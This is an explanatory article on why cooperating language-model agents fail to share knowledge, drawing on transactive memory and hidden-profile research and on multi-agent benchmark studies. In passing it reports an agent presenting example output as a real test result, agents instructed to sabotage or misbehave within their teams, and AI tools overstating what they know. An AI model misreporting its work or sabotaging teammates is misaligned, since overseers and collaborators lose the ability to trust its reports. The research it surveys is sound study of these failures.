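# Failures of shared understanding among cooperating language model agents

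## How agent teams divide work and what their members can get wrong about each other

A language model agent is a large language model run in a loop with instructions, tools and its own record of what it has seen. On each turn, the model reads the record and writes either a message or a call to a tool, such as a web search or a command that runs code. The surrounding software carries out the call and adds the result to the record for the next turn. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines agents more briefly as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop", a definition the programmer Simon Willison quotes in a blog post.

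An agent team is two or more agents working towards one goal, with no built-in conflict of interest. Companies often form one gradually. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, give the example of a firm whose departments each automate their own work. When the personnel department's agent onboards a new employee, it has to coordinate with the agents that open computer accounts and those that set up pay.

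Agent teams are in wide use by late 2026. Mukherjee (2026), in *Why multi-agent orchestration is replacing single-prompt AI for small businesses*, describes even small firms adopting them. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that 10,000 OpenAI agents together settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. But agent teams also fail often. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, measured failure rates between 41% and 86.7% across seven open-source systems, though the models they used are now well out of date.

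### What an agent knows, and who hands out the work

An agent's context is the text available to it when it acts: its instructions, the messages it has received, the results of its tool calls and its own earlier output. The agent can use other information only if the model learned it in training or the agent can look it up. Here, an agent "knows" something if the information is available to it in one of these ways, and "assumes" something only in the sense that its messages and actions would make sense if that thing were true. Reid and colleagues similarly caution that they use words like "plan" and "reason" to describe a model's outputs, without implying human-like thought.

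Two agents built on the same model have the same training, so any difference in what they know comes from their contexts and what their tools can access. Anyone with the logs can more or less list these differences. Nobody can do this for a team of human engineers, who differ in schooling, memory and habit.

In many teams, a coordinator agent divides the task and assigns the parts. HyperAgent, an open-source system for fixing software bugs, is typical. Its coordinator, the Planner, works with a Navigator that searches the code, an Editor that changes it and an Executor that runs tests. According to Cemri and colleagues, each assignment from the Planner has one field for background and reasons and another for instructions. The assignments go into queues, and several agents can work through them at the same time. Other teams leave less to a coordinator because their developers set the order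 of work in advance. MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, passes a project through a fixed sequence of roles.

### How information passes between agents

Most teams rely on messages. One agent writes text, and the software places it in another agent's context. The receiver gets only what the sender wrote.

Agents can also share files, but a file enters an agent's context only when that agent opens it. Wroblewski (2026), in *Crazy Agent Scale*, took notes at an event where developers compared experiences with very large teams. One of them, Clement Pang, advised keeping a project's specification where all the agents can read, search and edit it. Pang had found that agents with such a space soon used it for logs and research too. However, an agent still needs some reason to think the answer is in a file before opening it.

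The remaining option is a shared transcript, in which every agent sees the same running conversation. Cemri and colleagues tried something similar with AG2, an open-source toolkit for building agents. A problem solver, a coder and a verifier worked together on mathematics exercises, and the verifier reviewed the discussion before closing it. A shared transcript comes closest to giving every agent the same view, but it takes a lot of compute because every agent has to read everything. It also leaves out each agent's own instructions and any work an agent did but didn't post.

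### Why some knowledge stays private

Giving every agent all the information is feasible in a small team, but it gives up much of the reason for having a team. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a guide for developers, recommends handing a subtask to a separate agent when it produces more than about 1,000 tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one) and most of that text is irrelevant to the main task. In the guide's example, one agent reads a customer's full order history and sends the main agent a summary of 50 to 100 tokens. By design, only the agent that read the history has the rest of it.

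In very large teams, no agent can read everything the others write. OpenAI's figures for the Navier–Stokes run, which Willison also quotes, are about 130 billion tokens of output and 2.7 million messages in roughly 88 hours, or about one message for every 48,000 tokens written. This average is crude because it doesn't account for the length of the messages or for what the agents may have put in shared files. Still, no agent's context could have held 130 billion tokens, and most of what any one agent worked out cannot have reached most of the others.

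Summaries are also risky because the agent writing one has to judge what matters to a reader whose context it cannot see. Cemri and colleagues recorded a HyperAgent run on a bug in pylint, a program that checks Python code. Pylint was printing a raw error dump when a user typed an option it did not recognise. The Navigator agent found the cause and drafted a fix. Its message to the Planner agent named the file and the function and quoted some code, but left out both the diagnosis and the fix. The Planner then began investigating how to change the error handling.

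Private knowledge can sometimes help a team. In Wroblewski's notes, code reviewers that never saw the discussion behind a piece of code regularly spot an option that its author had not considered. A team can function with divided knowledge as long as its members act according to who knows what. This requires partner modelling, which means working out what another agent knows, intends or has done, and acting on it.

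### A login that kept failing

A trace is the full log of a run, including its messages, tool calls and outputs. The roughly 150 traces that Cemri and colleagues first studied by hand averaged more than 15,000 lines each. Their public dataset, *MAD*, holds 1,642 traces, each with the name of the system, the model, the task and labels for what went wrong.

The run took place in AppWorld, a test environment with working imitations of everyday services such as a music player, a shop and e-mail. Cemri and colleagues built a team of agents for it. A supervisor agent coordinates the team, receives the user's task and has access to the user's passwords, name, e-mail address and contact details. Each service has its own agent, which has the documentation for that service. The service agents talk to the supervisor one at a time and have instructions to ask it for clarification whenever they need to.

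A team of agents had to log in to a phone service. The supervisor agent used the user's e-mail address as the username, but the phone agent had documentation showing that the username is a phone number. The login failed. The phone agent did not tell the supervisor the required format, and the supervisor did not ask. The logins kept failing until the whole task failed.

Between them, the two agents had all the information they needed. The phone agent had the rule, and the supervisor had the user's contact details, presumably including the number. One short message in either direction would have been enough. This is obvious to someone reading the trace, which shows both agents' views, but neither agent could see both. Cemri and colleagues label the case "information withholding" in their taxonomy of failures. The label describes the missing message and should not be taken to imply a motive.

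At least four different errors could have produced the same log:

- The supervisor may have been wrong about who knows what. If nothing in its context marked the phone agent as the one with the login rules, it had no reason to put the question there. Research on human teams deals with such errors under the heading of transactive memory.
- The two agents may have had different pictures of what the task requires. On many websites the username is an e-mail address, and a supervisor working from that pattern would look for the fault somewhere else. The concept here is the shared mental model. Another AppWorld run shows this sort of error more plainly. The Spotify agent asked for an access token, which is a temporary pass that a service issues after a login. The supervisor went looking for it among the stored passwords, and the team ended up using a password as the token. In that run an agent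 did ask.
- The phone agent may have been wrong about what was mutually known. It had the username format in its own context and may have acted as if the supervisor had it too, in which case there was nothing to say. This is a matter of common ground.
- Neither agent may have taken it as its job to check. After the first failure somebody had to find out the reason, and each could leave that to the other: the phone service was the phone agent's business, and the credentials were the supervisor's. Psychologists call the general pattern diffusion of responsibility. A related mistake about checking turns up in a HyperAgent run, where the Executor remarked that the output it had given was "just an example" and the Planner thanked it for running the test, then carried on as though the test had passed.

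The four errors can't be told apart from the trace alone, because it records what the agents wrote and all four lead to the same silence. A developer could learn more by stopping the run after the first failed login and asking the supervisor which agent has the phone documentation. If the supervisor answers correctly, it probably failed to ask for some reason other than not knowing which agent had the documentation. This evidence is imperfect, because the question enters the supervisor's context and may prompt a better answer than the supervisor would have acted on unprompted.

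There is also a simpler possible explanation, which requires no theory of teams: the run may just have needed a better prompt. The service agents were instructed to ask the supervisor for clarification, but the description of the system mentions no instruction to volunteer what their documentation contained. Nothing was unclear to the phone agent, so it had nothing to ask about.

### What a concept must do to count as an explanation

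Concepts from the study of human teams are easy to fit to a trace after the fact, and four of them fit the phone login. A concept explains failures only if it predicts where they will and will not occur, does better than saying "communication failed", and points to a fix that works for the reason the concept gives.

If errors about who knows what cause many of the failures in AppWorld, failures should be concentrated at steps where one agent has the necessary fact and nothing in the supervisor's context points to that agent. They should become rare when every agent has all the documentation. There should also be some failures that these errors don't explain. In one run that Cemri and colleagues recorded, agents reviewed each other's answers to a problem about a painter with seven rooms left to paint at seven hours a room. One agent had answered 14 hours. It read another agent's solution,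 agreed that the correct answer was 49, and then gave 14 again as its final answer. No information in that exchange was private, so divided knowledge should not be used to explain the failure. If it were, it is hard to see what would count as evidence against the explanation.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares teams that share a coordinator and a workspace with systems in which each agent holds its own context. It predicts that lost conversation history, restarted conversations and repeated steps do not occur in the second kind of system, because they require a shared process, but that something close to the failure to ask for clarification gets worse there. The comparison applies only partly to agent teams, since some of the failures it covers depend on agents answering to different people.

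"Communication failed" is true of the phone login, and of nearly every failure in which one agent lacked a fact that another had. It doesn't specify which message was missing, who should have sent it or why nobody did. Cemri and colleagues point out that missing information can look the same in a log whether one agent withheld it, another ignored it or the system lost part of the history. Reid and colleagues list misread, lost and endlessly looping messages as one type of failure and wrong assumptions about another agent's knowledge, goals or behaviour as another. The separation seems right for the phone login, where the channel worked and the agents could write to each other in ordinary language. A more useful concept than "communication failed" has to help us predict something that the phrase does not. For example, we might predict that of two teams exchanging the same number of messages,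 the one whose coordinator has a correct list of who holds what will fail less.

Interpreting fixes requires the same care. If a developer pasted the phone documentation into the supervisor's instructions, the login would very likely succeed. That would be a good repair but weak evidence about the cause, because it removes the private knowledge and all four accounts predict that it will help. A better test would tell the supervisor, in one added line, that the phone agent has the documentation for the phone service, without giving its contents. If the login failed because the supervisor didn't know who had the information, the supervisor should now ask about the username, and the question should appear in the trace before the successful login. A line of the same length on another subject should make no difference. If the logins succeed without such a question, the added line helped for another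 reason, perhaps only by making the phone service more prominent in the supervisor's context.

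## Transactive memory: knowing which agent knows what

If the phone login failed because the supervisor agent didn't know which agent had the username rule, it was a failure of transactive memory. The psychologist Daniel Wegner and two colleagues introduced the term in 1985 to describe how couples remember things between them, and Wegner developed the theory in *Transactive Memory* (1987). For example, someone who doesn't know where the candles are during a blackout can ask a partner who does.

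### The parts of the system

In a transactive memory system, each member has its own knowledge and a directory of beliefs about what the other members know. Members use their directories in three processes. In encoding, they decide who is responsible for a subject and pass new information about it to that member. In storage, the responsible member keeps the details, while the others keep only a note of where to find them. In retrieval, a member who needs the information works out who has it and asks.

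*Transactive Memory in Close Relationships* (Wegner, Raymond and Erber, 1991) compares transactive memory to separate computers that share their memory. Each computer keeps a short, current record of what is on the others and goes to them for the details. *A Computer Network Model of Human Transactive Memory* (Wegner, 1995) lists design problems shared by computer networks and human groups, including how to keep directories up to date and how to allocate information to members. It is therefore fairly natural to apply the theory to software agents.

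People fill in their directories from whatever evidence they have. With strangers, they fall back on stereotypes about age or sex. Couples also make agreements, so whoever takes on the bills becomes the source for financial questions. People also infer what someone knows from the information that person had access to, so the partner who took the call about a party probably knows the address.

Members' directories of who knows what also have to match. Andrea Hollingshead argued that members decide what to learn according to what they expect the others to learn, and that this division works only if their expectations agree. If two partners each expect the other to remember an address, neither learns it. Lewis and Herndon (2011), in *Transactive Memory Systems*, report Hollingshead's finding that whether pairs divided up the material depended partly on whether the task rewarded them for remembering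 different things or the same things. A group can also agree about who knows what and be wrong. Brandon and Hollingshead (2004), in *Transactive Memory Systems in Organizations*, distinguish the accuracy of members' beliefs about each other's expertise from sharedness, the degree to which members have the same picture of the system.

A directory is hard to observe directly in a working team, so in 2003 Kyle Lewis published a scale that measures three signs instead: specialization (members know different things), credibility (they rely on each other's knowledge) and coordination (they combine that knowledge smoothly). Lewis and Herndon warn against treating these signs as parts of the transactive memory system itself. A team might coordinate well only because one person plans everything, so the signs count as evidence only when they occur together. Lewis and Herndon also object to the common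 shorthand definition, "a shared understanding of who knows what", because it leaves out how knowledge is divided among members and the exchanges that use it. By their standard, a list of agents in a coordinator's instructions is a directory but not yet a transactive memory system.

### Experiments on couples and work groups

Wegner and colleagues tested the theory on 59 dating couples. Some people worked with their own partner and others with a stranger of the opposite sex from another couple. Each pair studied 64 sentences without discussion, trying to remember an underlined word or phrase in each. The sentences covered seven subjects, such as food, history and television. In some pairs, the experimenters made one person responsible for certain subjects and the other for the rest. Everyone expected to be tested as a pair, but the experimenters tested people separately and counted the underlined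 items that at least one member of the pair recalled.

With no assigned subjects, couples recalled an average of 31.40 items and pairs of strangers recalled 27.64. Assigning subjects lowered the couples' average to 23.75, apparently because it disrupted their own way of dividing the subjects. It seemed to raise the strangers' average, but not significantly, and the paper gives two conflicting sets of averages for them. On a questionnaire, partners agreed about which of them knew more in an average of 5.52 of the seven subjects, compared with 3.5 expected from guessing.

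These results only partly support the theory. Nobody in the experiment asked a partner for anything, so the results concern encoding and not retrieval. Partners also didn't duplicate more of each other's learning, which they should have done if the two divisions had simply clashed. Instead, each person remembered less, most noticeably in subjects that were theirs by both habit and assignment. Wegner and colleagues had not predicted this and offered only tentative reasons for it.

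Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995), in *Group Versus Individual Training and Group Performance*, applied the idea to work groups. They taught people to assemble transistor radios, some in groups and others individually. A week later, everyone worked in same-gender groups of three. People who had trained in a group stayed in it, and those who had trained individually joined new groups. Each group recalled the procedure and then built a radio. The groups that had trained together recalled more and built better radios. Liang and colleagues concluded from videotapes that joint training helped mainly by building a transactive memory system.

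Moreland and colleagues later gave separately trained groups a team-building exercise, and these groups still did worse than those that had trained together. This suggests that joint training doesn't help only because people get to know and like each other. In 2000 Moreland and Myaskovsky replaced joint training with feedback that ranked everyone's skills, and performance improved even though the members had not communicated beforehand. This may be the most useful result for software agents, because a designer can write such information down. Yan, Hollingshead and colleagues (2021), in *Communication in Transactive Memory Systems*, reviewed 64 studies and likewise concluded that a transactive memory system can form and work without direct communication between members. They also found that groups with a well-developed system don't always share information well.

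An outdated directory of who knows what can hurt a group's performance. Lewis and Herndon describe a 2007 laboratory study in which groups developed a transactive memory system, then lost one member and gained another. The groups tended to stick to their old arrangements and did worse on an assembly task. Their low scores came more from errors in how members learned and retrieved information than from gaps in what they believed about each other. When the experimenters coached groups to pause and think about what their members knew, the problem disappeared, and these groups did better than groups whose membership had not changed. In *Hivemind*, a proposal for sharing knowledge through AI assistants, Sundaresan (2026) writes that people in organizations get busy, stop updating the directory and eventually abandon it.

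Some groups seem to manage without a transactive memory system. Lewis and Herndon cite emergency response groups that coordinated well without its usual features, despite shifting goals and changing members. An agent team that exists for an hour may be more like these groups than like couples.

### Three agents and four facts

An agent's directory lists another agent as the holder of a fact if it would name that agent when asked who has the fact. Suppose a team of agents runs a web shop. A coordinator assigns work to a database agent and a payments agent, and the work depends on four facts. The table shows which agents have each fact and which agents each directory lists for it.

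| Fact | Who has it | Coordinator's directory | Database agent's directory | Payments agent's directory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of order numbers | Database agent | Payments agent | Itself | Database agent |
| Refund limit | Payments agent | Nobody | Payments agent | Itself |
| Time of the last backup | Nobody | Database agent | Coordinator | Database agent |
| Customer's address | Coordinator and payments agent | Itself only | Coordinator | Itself only |

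Let H(b, f) be 1 if agent b has fact f, and 0 otherwise. Let D(a, b, f) be 1 if agent a's directory lists b as having f, and 0 otherwise. An entry is wrong when D(a, b, f) differs from H(b, f). Each of the three agents has entries about two others on four facts, which makes 24 entries. Nine are wrong, so accuracy is 15/24, or about 63%. Five of the nine errors are the coordinator's, and these probably matter most because the coordinator hands out the work. Directories can also agree and still be wrong. The coordinator and the payments agent both list the database agent as knowing the time of the last backup, but it doesn't.

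Six kinds of error can follow:

- Relying on an agent that lacks the fact. The coordinator asks the payments agent for the format of order numbers. If the payments agent replies that it doesn't know, the mistake costs little. If it makes up a plausible format, the team goes on to use it.
- Not asking the agent that has the fact. The coordinator lists nobody for the refund limit, so it guesses. The trace contains no question about refunds, just as the phone login contained no question about usernames.
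- A fact nobody stores. The coordinator and the database agent each expect the other to have recorded the time of the backup. Wegner and colleagues describe the same lapse in couples who change their arrangements without a clear handover. Correcting the directories would reveal the gap but would not recover the fact.
- A fact stored twice. The coordinator and the payments agent have both looked up the customer's address, and neither lists the other. One lookup was unnecessary, and if the customer moves, one copy may change without the other. The spare copy does help if one of the agents fails.
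- An outdated entry. The payments agent may once have had the format of order numbers and lost it when the software restarted it with an empty context. The table can't distinguish this from an entry that was always wrong. A trace may, if the same question got a correct answer earlier in the run.
- Misjudged reliability. The database agent correctly lists the payments agent as having the refund limit, but may still give its answer too little weight. Entries of 0 and 1 don't capture this, so a fuller directory would also record how far to trust each agent on each subject.

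These errors look different in a trace. In the first, an agent asks the wrong agent a question; in the second, no agent asks; and in the last, the team may get a correct answer and then disregard it.

### What changes when the members are language models

Wegner's theory applies only to teams whose members know different things. Copies of one model differ only in their contexts and tools, so labelling one a database expert gives it no new facts about databases. A useful directory for such a team lists which agent has read which file or can use which service, and it may need to change at every turn. Teams that mix models are more like human teams because, as Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, different models have different training and strengths.

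The theory also requires members to retain what they have learned, but many agents keep no memory between runs. *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* (2026), a study of scholars working with AI, argues that stable specialization and coordinated retrieval require a partner that retains its share of the knowledge over time. In that study, the human still had to keep track of the project. Meske, Hermanns and Brachten (2026), in *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little*, interviewed 14 people who use AI at work and also found that people learned what the AI was good at, while the AI recognized their expertise only temporarily.

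Both studies concern one person working with an AI system. Agents in a team usually keep their contexts for at least part of a run, which may be long enough for a directory of who knows what to form and be useful. Designers can also save the directory for the next run. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026), for example, describes a memory that stores profiles of each agent's abilities, whereas the "transactive memory" in *United Minds or Isolated Agents?* (2025) is closer to a running summary of the discussion.

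Retrieval goes more smoothly if the member asked a question can tell whether it has the answer. Psychologists call knowledge of one's own memory metamemory, and Meske and colleagues conclude that generative AI lacks it. One interviewee complained that an AI "always acts as if it knows everything, even when it doesn't". If agents behave this way towards each other, a question to the wrong agent will do more harm than it would among people. The evidence is thin, though, since it consists of users' impressions of AI tools.

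People and agents also encode information differently. People save effort by not learning what a partner will remember. An agent's context contains whatever the software puts there, but the agent can still leave a file unopened or omit something from a summary. Cases where no agent has stored a fact should therefore occur mostly at handovers and when the software shortens an old context.

Human groups usually build their directories through experience. In an agent team, a designer usually writes the directory, often as a list of roles in the coordinator's instructions. The experiment by Moreland and Myaskovsky suggests that this need not be a disadvantage. An agent's name probably also affects what others expect it to know, much as stereotypes do between strangers. The name "payments agent" suggests that the agent knows about refunds, even if the instructions don't mention them. In Sundaresan's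 account, people fail to keep their directories up to date. This should be easier with software, which can record each file an agent opens if a developer builds that in.

Some of the human findings therefore apply to agents better than others. The benefit of knowing who knows what doesn't seem to depend on anything peculiar to people, and neither does the harm from outdated beliefs about it. Restarting an agent is a form of turnover, and a coordinator may go on relying on what the agent used to know. Pausing to ask every agent what information it has would be an easy remedy to try. Training together should not help agents that start each run afresh, because they would retain nothing from it. The interference that Wegner and colleagues found in couples is also unlikely in new teams, which have no earlier arrangement to disturb.

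### Recognizing the best-informed agent and following it

A correct directory helps only if the team acts on it, as human groups seem to do. Pappu and colleagues cite studies in which groups that learned who their expert was did as well as the expert, and they tested whether agent teams do the same.

Teams of four agents discussed a problem for four rounds and then voted. In one condition the agents had to work out for themselves who the expert was, and in another their instructions named the expert. Pappu and colleagues divide the team's shortfall into two parts. Where a higher score is better:

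- identification gap = team's score with the expert named − team's score without
- leveraging gap = expert's score alone − team's score with the expert named

The identification gap is the team's loss from not knowing which agent to follow, and the leveraging gap is its loss from not following an expert it has identified.

Two of the tasks came from research on human groups. Teams ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the moon or a fire on a yacht, and one agent on each team had expert reasoning about every item. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, small models that are now well out of date. The teams' ranking errors were 79% larger than the expert's in the moon task and 56% larger in the yacht task when the instructions didn't name the expert, and 82% and 59% larger when they did. Naming the expert made no measurable difference, even though the researchers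 had tuned the instructions to encourage deference to the expert.

Naming the experts did help in a third task, ranking candidates for student president. In this hidden-profile task, the facts every agent has favour the wrong candidate, and the facts that only one agent has reveal the right one. When one agent had all the hidden facts, naming that agent cut the teams' excess error from 99% to 74%. When each agent had the hidden facts about one candidate, naming the experts cut it from 66% to 17%. The 17% has a standard error of about 18 percentage points, so it is compatible with no excess error.

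Judging from the transcripts, the teams may have done so badly on the moon task because they compromised with the expert instead of deferring. In one transcript, a non-expert wanted to move a portable heating unit up the list. The expert refused, explaining that the crew would be on the light side of the moon and that spacesuits regulate temperature. Another agent acknowledged these points but proposed eighth place as a compromise. Pappu and colleagues used a language model to classify the messages and found that teams whose non-experts proposed more compromises fell further short of the expert (r = 0.55 for the moon task and 0.69 for the election). Teams whose non-experts deferred more came closer. These are only correlations, and when the expert's ranking is nearly right, almost any compromise will make the result worse. The trends in the yacht task were in the same direction but were not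 significant.

Larger teams did worse relative to the expert, even when they knew which agent was the expert. But the tendency to compromise may also protect a team. When one agent had the worst possible ranking and was told to sabotage the others, team performance barely fell.

Pappu and colleagues conclude that following the expert is the main difficulty, but their results on standard AI benchmarks are less clear. On these benchmarks, the teams mixed stronger and weaker models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the expert could change with every question. The ceiling in the table is the score a team would get if it followed a member with the right answer whenever it had one. The two gaps are calculated from the scores that Pappu and colleagues report.

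| Benchmark | Expert not named | Expert named | Ceiling | Identification gap (points) | Leveraging gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (academic subjects) | 86.0% | 86.0% | 91.8% | 0.0 | 5.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 76.0% | 83.0% | 88.8% | 7.0 | 5.8 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 51.0% | 60.0% | 62.3% | 9.0 | 2.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 28.0% | 36.0% | 47.5% | 8.0 | 11.5 |
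| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 63.0% | 75.0% | 79.0% | 12.0 | 4.0 |

On three of the five benchmarks, naming the expert closed more than half of the gap. The 41.1% loss on Humanity's Last Exam came from teams whose instructions did not name the expert, although the paper's abstract describes losses of up to 41.1% "even when explicitly told who the expert is". The same calculation gives about 24% for teams that were told. Each benchmark had only 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be chance.

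Telling a team which agent is the expert on each question also gives it more help than a real directory could. It often amounts to pointing out the agent with the right answer, whereas a designer would know at best which model tends to be better at a subject. The identification gap is an indirect measure, because it compares scores without recording whom the agents considered the expert. A team might recognize its expert unaided but follow it only when told to, and it would then look as if the team had failed to identify the expert. Asking each agent privately, just before the vote, whom it considers best informed would more cleanly separate recognizing the expert from following it.

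Heo, Kim and Suh (2026), in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, studied the reverse case, in which a team has to recognize an unreliable member. Four agents made soup in a version of Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, over 720 episodes. In three of the four conditions, hidden instructions made Player 2 misbehave about 30% of the time. For every type of misbehaviour, teammates directed a correction at Player 2 in at least 88% of episodes.

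Recovery was less reliable. When Player 2 promised one thing and did another, performance improved after the team noticed, and in nearly half of the corrections the speaker changed its own plan instead of giving Player 2 an order. When Player 2 put ingredients on out-of-the-way tables, teammates addressed Player 2 in 97% of episodes but also described the problem in the same message in only 31%. There was no clear recovery in those games. Heo and colleagues also instructed agents to identify whoever was causing a breakdown. This helped with the hardest kind of misbehaviour but cut output by 37.5% in teams where nobody was misbehaving, so a team whose members are mostly reliable would lose a lot of output by taking this precaution.

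## Information that only one agent holds

Naming the experts helped Pappu and colleagues' agent teams on the election task. This task is a hidden profile, a problem in which the facts that all members hold favour a wrong answer and the unshared facts reveal the right one. No member can find the right answer alone, so the group succeeds only if its members tell each other what they know. The idea comes from an experiment in which students chose a candidate in a similar election.

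### Why groups discuss what everyone already knows

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four university students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points, four bad ones and four neutral ones. B and C each had four good points, four bad ones and eight neutral ones. When every member read all of these points, 83% of groups chose A. In other groups, each member read only two of A's good points but all four of the bad ones. These groups still had all eight good points between them, yet only 18% chose A.

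Discussion tended to strengthen the members' first impressions, although it could have corrected them. Where the partial descriptions all favoured B, 61% of students preferred B before the discussion and 75% did afterwards. Groups usually chose whichever candidate had the most supporters at the start.

Stasser and Titus explain this with a model of which facts people mention. A fact that everyone has is more likely to come up because more people can raise it. For example, if each person in a group of four independently has a 30% chance of raising any fact they have, a fact that all four have has a 76% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7⁴), compared with 30% for a fact that only one has. People also tend to mention facts that support their current preference, which in a hidden profile is usually wrong.

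Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies of hidden profiles in a 2012 meta-analysis. According to *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), the meta-analysis found that groups discussed far more shared than unshared information, and that they found the right answer significantly less often than groups whose members all had full information. In *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award, and only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

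Telling a group who is expert in what seems to help. *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, a summary of the research for general readers, lists awareness of each other's expertise among the conditions that bring out unshared facts. When expertise is public, the others can know whom to ask, and the expert can know that they expect something. In *Group composition and decision making*, by Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, groups of strangers were best at identifying a suspect when everyone had all the clues, but groups that included people who knew each other were best when critical clues were unshared. Familiarity brings more than knowledge of who knows what, so this result is only indirect support.

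A team can fail on a hidden profile even if nobody's directory contains a mistake. In the web shop example, the coordinator needed the refund limit but had no entry for who had it. In a hidden profile, an agent may not know that the missing fact exists, so it can't ask for it. The agent that has the fact may not know that the others lack it, so it has no particular reason to mention it. Knowing that others may have different information is not enough to prevent this. Stasser and Titus warned all their students that other group members might have information they lacked, but most groups still chose the wrong candidate.

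### The evacuation task

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) adapts the method for language models in HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 tasks. Unlike the students, the agents are not warned that their information differs.

In one task, four agents must decide where to evacuate a village. All four have the same seven facts:

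- West City is across a bridge.
- East Town is through a tunnel.
- North Hill is up a driveway or walking trails.
- West City has hotels ready with supplies.
- East Town offers shelter and volunteers.
- North Hill has a usable school, but it lacks privacy.
- A mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill.

North Hill looks like the worst choice. Each agent also has one private fact.

| Agent | Private fact | What it suggests on its own |
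|---|---|---|
| 1 | The river is just below the bridge | The bridge is still usable |
| 2 | A dam upstream will release water in a minute | The river will rise, but perhaps not far enough to matter |
| 3 | The supply truck was heading to the tunnel | The tunnel is probably open |
| 4 | A massive fire is blocking the supply truck | A road somewhere is blocked |

The facts about the river and the dam together rule out West City, because the water will cover the bridge. The facts about the truck and the fire rule out East Town, because the fire must be on the way to the tunnel. That leaves North Hill, which cars can still reach by the driveway.

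The team needs all four private facts, because any three contain only one complete pair and rule out only one of the two wrong answers. An agent also can't easily tell that its own fact is important. For example, the position of a supply truck seems barely relevant to where to evacuate until someone mentions the fire.

Each agent votes, takes part in a discussion and votes again. The agents speak in turn, see every message and are instructed to write only one or two sentences at a time. Li and colleagues compare the agents' accuracy before and after the discussion with that of single agents that have all the facts from the start.

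### Results on 65 tasks

Across 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, teams averaged 30.1% after discussion, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%. Gemini-2.5-Pro did best, with 67.1% as a team and 98.1% as a single agent with all the facts. GPT-5-Nano gained nothing from discussion. Models that reasoned well alone did not reliably do well in teams. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning had the largest gap between the two scores, at 75 percentage points.

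Li and colleagues also gave three of the tasks to 96 people in groups of four, who had 15 minutes to chat and earned money for correct answers. A useful measure for comparing them with agents is the share of the possible gain that discussion achieved:

- share achieved = (accuracy after discussion − accuracy before) ÷ (accuracy with all the facts − accuracy before)

People's success rate rose from 12.5% to 38.5%. With full information it was 60.4%, so they achieved about 54% of the possible gain. The success rate of GPT-4.1 agents rose from 0.8% to 23.3%, about 31% of the possible gain, as their rate with full information was 73.3%. The agents were better than people at solving the tasks when they had all the facts, but worse at bringing the facts together.

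Li and colleagues also tested longer discussions as a possible easy remedy, using GPT-4.1 on three tasks. Accuracy rose from 10.8% after 5 rounds to 20.0% after 10 and 23.3% after 15, then fell to 13.3% after 20. They attribute the drop to agents reinforcing a wrong consensus, but the margins of error are wide enough that it could be chance.

Asking the agents to adopt a cooperative style or to reason step by step made almost no difference. Telling them that their information differed raised accuracy to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. The first of these two prompts closed only about a quarter of the gap to 73.3%, which suggests that the agents didn't fail only because they were unaware that their information differed. The limit of one or two sentences may explain some of the remaining gap, since an agent can hardly state eight facts in so few sentences.

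Larger teams were generally less accurate after discussion, scoring 51.4% with three agents, 32.1% with four, 18.0% with five, 28.3% with six and 2.3% with seven. The figures for five or more agents are based on five tasks per team size. Larger teams also have more private facts to share. If each fact had an independent 80% chance of being mentioned, all of them would come up in 51% of three-agent teams but only 21% of seven-agent teams. Some decline is therefore expected even if each agent shares as readily as in a smaller team, although the result for seven agents is much lower than this simple calculation suggests.

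### Sharing facts or using them

A team can fail because agents don't share their private facts or because they don't use the facts that are shared. Li and colleagues tried to separate these causes on 18 tasks. In one condition, the software added everything each agent knew to its first message. In another, an extra agent, the secretary, summarized in every round what the others had shared. The secretary could make shared facts harder to overlook but could not reveal facts that an agent hadn't shared.

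| Condition | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Discussion with a secretary | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Exchange, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Forced disclosure | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Forcing the agents to share their facts nearly eliminated the failures, so both models could use the facts once they had them. They seem to do this better than people. Research on human groups suggests that almost half would fail even after exchanging every relevant fact, because people judge new facts in light of their first preference.

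Li and colleagues conclude that agents fail at bringing out facts rather than at reasoning about them. The GPT-4.1 results fit this well, because adding a secretary helped only a little. The Gemini-2.5-Flash results are less clear. The secretary raised accuracy by 54 points without access to any undisclosed facts, so the Gemini agents had probably been disclosing many facts that the team failed to use. The secretary's summaries may also have prompted agents to disclose more.

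Forcing the agents to disclose their facts would help whether they had thought the facts unimportant, assumed that everyone had them or run out of space, so it doesn't show why they hadn't shared them. The same is true of pasting the phone documentation into the supervisor's instructions.

The baselines in the table are also surprisingly low compared with scores on the whole benchmark. Judging from the results by team size, GPT-4.1 averaged about 34% on the whole benchmark after ordinary discussion, and Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 55.0%. Scores on a random sample of tasks would be unlikely to be so much lower, so the runs may have differed in some other way, such as the number of rounds. Forced disclosure still helps a great deal when measured from 34%, but the true gain may be much smaller than the one in the table.

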